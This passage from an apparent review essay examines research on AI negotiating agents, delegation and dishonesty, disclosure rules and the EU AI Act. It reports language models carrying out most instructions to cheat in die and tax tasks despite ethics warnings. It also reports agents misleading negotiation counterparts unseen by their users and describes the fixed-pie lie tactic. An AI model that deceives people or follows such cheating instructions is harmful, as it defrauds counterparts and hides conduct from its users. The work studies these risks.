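Mell and colleagues call the picture "somewhat bleak" and write that participants "became more vicious, not less". The combined scores support this only weakly. The two groups changed in significantly different ways (p = .02), but the rise after a tough opponent was not significant on its own (p = .16), while the fall after a fair opponent was (p = .03). It would be at least as accurate to say that ten minutes with a fair opponent made people want a more honest agent. The groups also happened to start 0.2 points apart, with the tough group lower, so some of the change may be scores returning towards the average.

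The separate scores give more support to the pessimistic reading. Willingness to misrepresent rose by almost half a point after a tough opponent, but the combined score partly hides this because participants overall became less willing to withhold information (5.19 to 4.91). Neither paper reports a separate test of the rise in misrepresentation, though. Mell and colleagues suggest that people were playing tit-for-tat. If so, it was an odd form of it, because the opponents had bargained hard but honestly, and the agents would be deceiving other people who had done nothing to provoke it.

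Everybody in Study 3 programmed an agent, so the experiment shows how experience changes people's instructions but can't show whether having an agent makes them less ethical. The evidence that it does is the one significant difference in Study 1, between what people said they would authorise an agent to do and what they said they would do themselves. Mell and colleagues acknowledge that negotiators often use tactics they don't endorse when asked. These studies don't fully support Gratch's 2023 contrast with face-to-face negotiation, because nobody in them negotiated face to face.

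### When programming an agent made people fairer

Gratch had also co-written a paper that concluded the opposite, that people are fairer when they act through an agent (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018, *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*). In the first of its four experiments, 197 people divided 20 lottery tickets between themselves and a stranger, once in the ultimatum game, where both sides get nothing if the offer is rejected, and once in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps their share even if the offer is rejected. People who programmed an agent to act for them offered an average of 7.22 tickets, compared with 6.39 for those who made the offer directly (p = .043).

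The other experiments tested how people respond to unfair treatment. In one, 198 people received an offer of two or three tickets out of 20. They accepted 39% of the time through an agent and 62% of the time in person. In another, 96 people negotiated over mobile phones with an opponent who barely conceded. Of those with an agent, 23% reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who bargained directly.

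De Melo and colleagues count these refusals as concern for fairness, because rejecting an unequal split upholds the norm of equal shares. But a selfish person might also reject one to avoid being exploited. The remaining evidence that agents make people treat others better is an effect of less than one ticket in 20 in the first experiment. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* adds some support from a different game, in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

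None of de Melo's experiments gave people a chance to lie, so the results don't directly contradict the ANTI studies. Someone could want an equal split and still be happy for their agent to bluff.

The 2018 paper attributes its results to the fact that people who program an agent must decide in advance how to answer every possible offer. This leads them to look for a consistent rule, which they find in social norms, instead of reacting to a single offer. Economists call this procedure the strategy method, and the third experiment, with 300 people, tested its effect without any agent. People who wrote down their answers in advance accepted unfair offers 46% of the time, about the same as people who programmed an agent (45%) and less often than those who answered on the spot (60%).

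Mell and colleagues use this idea to reconcile the two sets of findings. The ANTI asks people to approve general tactics, which may be easier to rationalise than a full list of decisions. This is plausible, but it fits the first experiment badly. The extra generosity appeared in that experiment even though proposers just told the agent what to offer, and so had no range of cases to work through.

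The 2018 results also bear on Gratch and Fast's point about retaliation. In the ultimatum game, people who reject an unfair offer give up their own share to punish the proposer. Across the two games, people accepted unfair offers about equally often from humans (50%) and from agents acting for humans (52%). They were also less generous to such agents, offering them 6.34 tickets compared with 7.27 for a human. So principals who expect an agent to protect them from retaliation may be wrong.

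### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues showed participants ten die rolls on a screen and paid them one cent for each point reported, so participants could profit by reporting a higher number than they saw. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it.

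| How people reported the rolls | Fully honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates were almost the same among those who did. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction lets them profit without explicitly asking for a lie. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares delegation to a buffer that "lowers your own moral accountability".

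In the figure for the dial, only people who chose the most accurate of its seven settings counted as honest, so even a single notch towards profit counted as partial cheating. The main findings still hold when the researchers use the size of the reported rolls instead.

The result for written rules matters more for Gratch's argument. A person who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can't pretend not to know what the machine will do, but a quarter of the rule-writers cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this.

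This result also fits poorly with de Melo's explanation, because writing a rule for each of six outcomes is very close to the strategy method, yet people who did so were less honest than people who acted on the spot. Rule-writers were still far more honest than people who used a dial, which agrees with Mell's suggestion that broad instructions are easier to rationalise than detailed ones. This raises a concern about the ANTI, on which people are reluctant to authorise misrepresentation (3.69) but quite willing to authorise tough bargaining (5.18), a scale that includes maximising their own gains at the opponent's expense. If an agent can work out for itself that lying serves that goal, the principal benefits from the lie without having approved it.

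The results so far compare using a machine with acting alone. Köbis and colleagues also compared machine agents with human ones, and people behaved much the same with both. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both kinds of agent and did not ask for significantly more cheating from the machine. A fourth study used a tax task in which undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. People who instructed machines intended to declare 82.9% of their income, against 85.0% for those who instructed humans, a small but significant difference.

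The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. A human agent is thus a partial check on the principal, much like the colleagues who call out transgressions in Gratch's 2023 statement, and a principal who switches to a machine loses that check.

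People may even seek out agents that won't object. In a supplementary study, people who chose an agent based on its record of past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they picked fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans.

The researchers then tried to stop the models from cheating. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all of which newer models have long since replaced, so the exact rates are dated. With no added warning, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die task and the others with 98%. The team wrote three warnings:

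- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity
- a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest
- a flat ban on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances

They placed each warning either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it received. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's request. In the tax task, the models cheated less even without a warning, and the same ban again worked best.

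ChatGPT wrote the general reminder for the team by summarizing ethics statements from the companies that made the models, according to Scientific American. "[Companies'] own language was not able to deter unethical requests," Rahwan told the magazine. The ban that worked is hard to apply widely because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a prohibition for it.

Agents can also mislead the other side when nobody has asked them to. Pan and colleagues compared negotiations in which an agent had only written instructions with others in which it could also consult its user, played by another language model. The agent misled the other side or otherwise treated it improperly about twice as often when the user was present, even if the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". The user could not see what the agents said to each other. A real user who had not authorised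 any deception could therefore believe the deal was honest, as Gratch and Fast warn.

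## Disclosure, consent and other safeguards

Gratch proposes few rules to accompany the warnings. In the 2021 survey, Gratch asks for caution and for evidence behind every application, then refers readers to other writers on ethics. The abstracts of *The Promise and Peril of Automated Negotiators*, by Gratch alone, and *The power to harm*, by Gratch and Fast, contain no rules on disclosure or consent.

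Chawla, Clever and colleagues write in *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (2021) that "transparency is the key". They want developers to be open about an agent's identity, its capabilities and any known misbehaviour. If the agent adapts to users' emotions, demographics or personality, they also recommend regular monitoring for offensive or discriminatory actions. Gratch is the last of the five authors. The advice fills one paragraph, which they included because the conference's theme that year was ethics.

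A company can easily tell customers that they are talking to software. Being open about the software's capabilities would also mean telling them, for example, that it estimates their mood from their messages and adjusts its offers. Few companies would volunteer that, and a company that wants its agent to lie won't list lying as a misbehaviour. Monitoring has the same weakness, because Chawla and colleagues propose it for "unexpected behaviors", and a company that orders its agent to manipulate people expects it to do so.

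The recommendations also leave out consent. The paper envisages agents that infer people's demographics and personality from their past activity on social media, but it doesn't suggest asking those people first.

### When people know they are talking to a machine

A rule that machines must identify themselves is most useful if people are more careful when they know they are dealing with a machine, but in one of Gratch's experiments this knowledge seems to have made them less careful.

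For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. Each had a spoken health-screening interview with SimSensei, an animated character designed to build rapport. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character. They told the others that it was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing its replies. Regardless of what participants were told, a human operated the character in some interviews and software ran it in the rest. Everyone was told that the system preserved their anonymity and that nobody else would be in the room, so the two stories differed mainly in whether someone was watching.

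People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, made less effort to look good, and found the system easier to use. Whether a human or a program really ran the character affected only the usability ratings.

The same team published a journal version led by Gale Lucas, a social psychologist at USC. The researchers wrote in it that the interviewer's power "comes from the sense that no one is observing or judging", according to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* Lucas told USC Today that people will admit different things in person than they will anonymously.

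The analysis covered only 154 of the 239 people, 77 for each story. The researchers dropped 21 sessions because the human operator had found out what the participant had been told. Most of the other people excluded had answered incorrectly when asked who controlled the interviewer. The result therefore describes people who believed what they were told, and a disclosure rule cannot ensure that belief.

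Gratch and colleagues compare the effect to an older survey technique in which people seal their written answers in an envelope. They answer more honestly, even though they know somebody will read the answers later. The team also cites a review by Weisband and Kiesler, which describes an "illusion of privacy" when people confide in computers. In a screening interview the privacy can indeed be an illusion, since the answers are of little use unless a clinician eventually sees them. The notice "you are talking to a computer" would be true, but it could still leave patients with a false idea of who will learn what they said. Saying who will read the answers would correct this, but it might reduce the candour that makes the interviewer useful.

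Candour is riskier in a negotiation because the fixed-pie lie depends on learning the victim's real priorities. People who feel that software can't judge them may reveal those priorities more freely, though the interview study didn't test this. But the emotional displays in the 2011 experiment swayed people who knew they faced a computer, so there is little reason to expect a label alone to protect people.

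In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) found no such candour towards machines. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The wording was the same for everyone, but some imagined talking to a doctor in person, some to a doctor through a computer and some to a chatbot.

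| Imagined partner | Willingness to disclose (mean) |
|---|---|
| Doctor, face to face | 4.78 |
| Doctor, through a computer | 4.23 |
| Chatbot | 3.85 |

People were significantly less willing to confide in the chatbot than in the doctor they imagined meeting in person. The comparison closest to the 2014 experiment, between the chatbot and the doctor on a screen, showed no significant difference (p = .150). That comparison was also weak, because many people in the on-screen doctor group seem to have thought the doctor was a machine. When asked whether they had chatted with a machine, that group averaged 5.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group.

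Alsaad and colleagues suggest that distrust outweighs any relief at not being judged. The two studies may be compatible, because people who mainly fear embarrassment have a reason to prefer a machine, while those who worry about where their data will go, or who want a person to be accountable, have a reason to prefer a doctor. The 2014 participants also had a real conversation, while those in 2026 only imagined one. A disclosure rule could therefore make some people more guarded and others less.

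### What people could agree to

Gratch's survey refers readers to works on ethics, including Roddy Cowie's *Ethical issues in affective computing*, a chapter in a handbook that Gratch co-edited. The chapter discusses consent much more than the survey does. Cowie takes up a proposal by Baumann and Döring that people should control access to information about their emotional states, and that whoever obtains such information must not exploit it. On their principle, a system that deals with emotions should do nothing that its users don't or can't endorse.

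Informed consent would help with the benign cases that trouble Gratch. A patient could agree in advance to reminders from a character that looks worried, knowing that it is software and why it looks that way. Students who practise against a lying agent have agreed to be lied to. But a car buyer would be unlikely to agree to an agent that detects their impatience in order to hold out for a higher price.

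Cowie also discusses Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's looser rule from 1999, that designers shouldn't try to persuade anyone of something they themselves wouldn't consent to be persuaded of. But under this rule, a hardened negotiator who doesn't mind being bluffed could approve a great deal of bluffing.

Cowie rejects the charge that affective computing is dishonest simply because machines show feelings they don't have, since dolls and the *Mona Lisa* do that too. He argues that people do object when the signs mislead them about how a system will behave, particularly if this affects their choices. Reverse appraisal suggests a similar test, which is whether a display is accurate evidence of what the machine will do next.

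Cowie adds a case in which nobody means to deceive. A virtual teacher or companion looks caring, so the user assumes it will be caring in other ways and relies on it for help it can't give. He thinks designers can hardly disclaim responsibility for such a natural inference. He wants users or their representatives to help identify likely misunderstandings during a system's design.

Cowie also asks how far back responsibility goes. If researchers build a basic system without intending to deceive, and somebody else adapts it for deception, he expects that the law and the public would probably blame the researchers unless they had taken active steps to prevent foreseeable abuse. This concern applies to *The Misrepresentation Game*, which gives working instructions for lying. Gratch and colleagues argue in its defence that researchers often have to model a malicious technique before they can propose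 countermeasures. The strength of that defence depends partly on whether the countermeasures work.

### Catching the liar

The most specific countermeasure is to propose the reverse of the liar's deal. Suppose the liar wants the pear most but claims to want the apple most, and offers to give up the apple and keep the pear and the banana. The victim can offer to take the pear and the banana instead and leave the liar the apple. By the values both sides have stated, each package is worth 3 points to each of them, so an honest partner should be indifferent between the two deals. By the liar's real preferences, the reversal cuts their score from 5 points to 1, so they must either accept a bad deal or retract what they said.

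The victim loses nothing by swapping, since both packages are worth the same to them. But they will only think of it if they suspect a deal that looks fair or routinely test such deals. Even if the liar accepts, the victim still has 3 points rather than the 4 that honest bargaining would bring. The benefit is information, which the victim must then use to reopen the negotiation.

Refusing a swap doesn't prove that someone lied either. An honest person might have grown attached to the pear, or have a reason for wanting the pear and the banana together that a simple ranking doesn't capture. A liar can invent such a reason, and language models are good at this, as shown by the one that made up a reason involving its farmers' drought-resistant crops. It is also impossible to propose a swap to an agent that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as the agents in the 2016 model do.

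Gratch and colleagues mention another sign of lying, a mismatch between what people say they want and what they offer. They also suggest that a negotiator could reduce the risk of exploitation by moving first and announcing false priorities of their own. This may protect the negotiator, but both sides would then be lying.

The second countermeasure is practice. The team was developing a tutoring system in which students would negotiate with lying agents to learn to detect and avoid deception. In a USC press release, *These Machines Want to Make You a Deal*, Good (2016) presents such training as preparation for future business leaders. Gratch told USC Today that the next step was to put virtual humans on the web. Wider access would matter because the people most exposed to a company's negotiating agent are customers who may use it once and have never taken a class in bargaining.

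The 2016 paper describes the tutor as work in progress and reports no data on whether students get better at spotting lies. Practice could also teach students to lie, since a tough opponent made people more willing to misrepresent in the experiment by Mell and colleagues. A course that used only ruthless opponents might therefore make students more willing to deceive others as well as harder to fool.

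The remaining protection comes from repeated dealings. A liar who gets caught damages their reputation and may lose later deals. Gratch and colleagues add that if a company lies in different ways to different customers, the customers could compare what they were told.

Comparing what an agent told different buyers is especially likely to expose the fixed-pie lie, because the agent claims to share each buyer's priorities. A dealer's agent would tell one buyer that the warranty matters most to the dealer and tell the next that the price does. But the buyers would need to find each other, keep records of what the agent said and have some reason to look, which they lack if they think they got a fair deal. Reputation also offers little protection in one-off purchases, and a company could say that its priorities change from sale to sale.

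A regulator or consumer group would be better placed to compare what an agent tells different people. It could send in test customers with different priorities and check whether the agent claims to share each customer's priorities. Neither the 2016 paper nor Chawla and colleagues propose this, but it would give monitors a specific behavior to look for, and it wouldn't depend on victims noticing anything.

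It would be simpler if the agent didn't lie. Scientific American reports that task-specific instructions worked best in the 2025 cheating experiments, but someone on the agent's side has to want honesty enough to write them.

### Errors, bias and the proposed ban

Another approach is to restrict what machines may learn about people's feelings. The first recommendation in the AI Now Institute's 2019 report was to ban affect recognition in important decisions. Gratch's complaint that the evidence was narrow is partly about scope, since the ban would also cover methods that combine expressions with other evidence about the situation, which is how he thinks people should use expressions.

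Gratch nevertheless concedes a good deal. He writes that there is good reason for caution and that naive users can easily misapply the technology. He also gives examples of its errors, several from his own laboratory:

- One program took a woman's name tag for the only face in the picture and tried to read its expression.
- Another fixed on a portrait of Abraham Lincoln in the background.
- A commercial face detector that the laboratory uses was much less accurate at detecting black faces.
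- When people look down, algorithms become more convinced that they are smiling.

Lighting and speech can distort the results too.

These examples support AI Now's case. Software might classify a job applicant who glances down at their notes as cheerful, and might fail to detect a black applicant at all. The evidence was narrow, but it concerned a kind of product that companies were already selling. Gratch cites press reports of face-scanning software in hiring and of Amazon marketing fear detection to the police. He also found that Amazon's warning about public-safety uses applied to recognising faces, not emotions.

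Cowie cites the lie detector as a precedent. People widely trusted it, although it was much more likely to stigmatise the innocent than to identify the guilty. He fears the same will happen when organisations use emotion detectors without understanding their limits, for example to monitor employees.

AI Now's proposal was also limited to important decisions, where somebody can lose a job because of a mistake. If regulators had strictly enforced Gratch's own demand that applications be "evidence-based", it would have kept much of the face-reading software of 2019 out of such decisions. The two sides differ mainly over better methods, which Gratch would allow once the evidence supports them and a ban would exclude until it was repealed.

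Better methods would address the complaint about errors, but they could also make manipulation more effective. The study by Chawla and colleagues gives an idea of how. They analysed 1,030 written negotiations in which pairs of people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Afterwards the participants rated how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked the other person. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in these ratings they could explain with background information, and how much more they could explain by adding the emotions both sides had expressed.

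| Information used | Satisfaction explained | Liking explained |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and personality | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| The same, plus emoticons | 6.3% | 9.7% |
| The same, plus a count of emotional words | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| The same, plus emotions scored by a language model | 12.5% | 20.0% |

The most sophisticated method of reading emotion explained about twice as much of the variation as the cruder ones, but left most of it unexplained. The conversations were between humans, and the model used to score them is now old. Chawla and colleagues want agents to use such information to keep people satisfied and willing to negotiate again. An exploitative agent could use it to judge how much it can take before the other side gets annoyed. Making fewer mistakes would help it do this, and working equally well on everybody would let it exploit everybody equally well. Gratch doesn't draw this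 conclusion in the survey.

### Rules in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules on manipulation, emotion recognition and disclosure. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The fixed-pie lie is deceptive, but a slightly worse phone contract is probably not significant harm to one customer. It is less clear how the rule applies when an agent uses the same lie on a hundred thousand customers.

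The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban is narrower than AI Now's proposal, which covered important decisions of any kind. It also applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover an agent that judges someone's anger from the wording of their messages or predicts it from the offers in a negotiation. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

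The Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement was originally set to start in August 2026. Organisations that use emotion recognition where it is still legal must generally tell the people exposed to it. The disclosure rule doesn't require an agent to reveal its tactics or what its owner really wants. A company could therefore comply by announcing that its negotiator is a bot. The bot could then falsely tell each customer that it wants exactly what they want, unless the harm was significant or another law, such as consumer protection law, forbade it.
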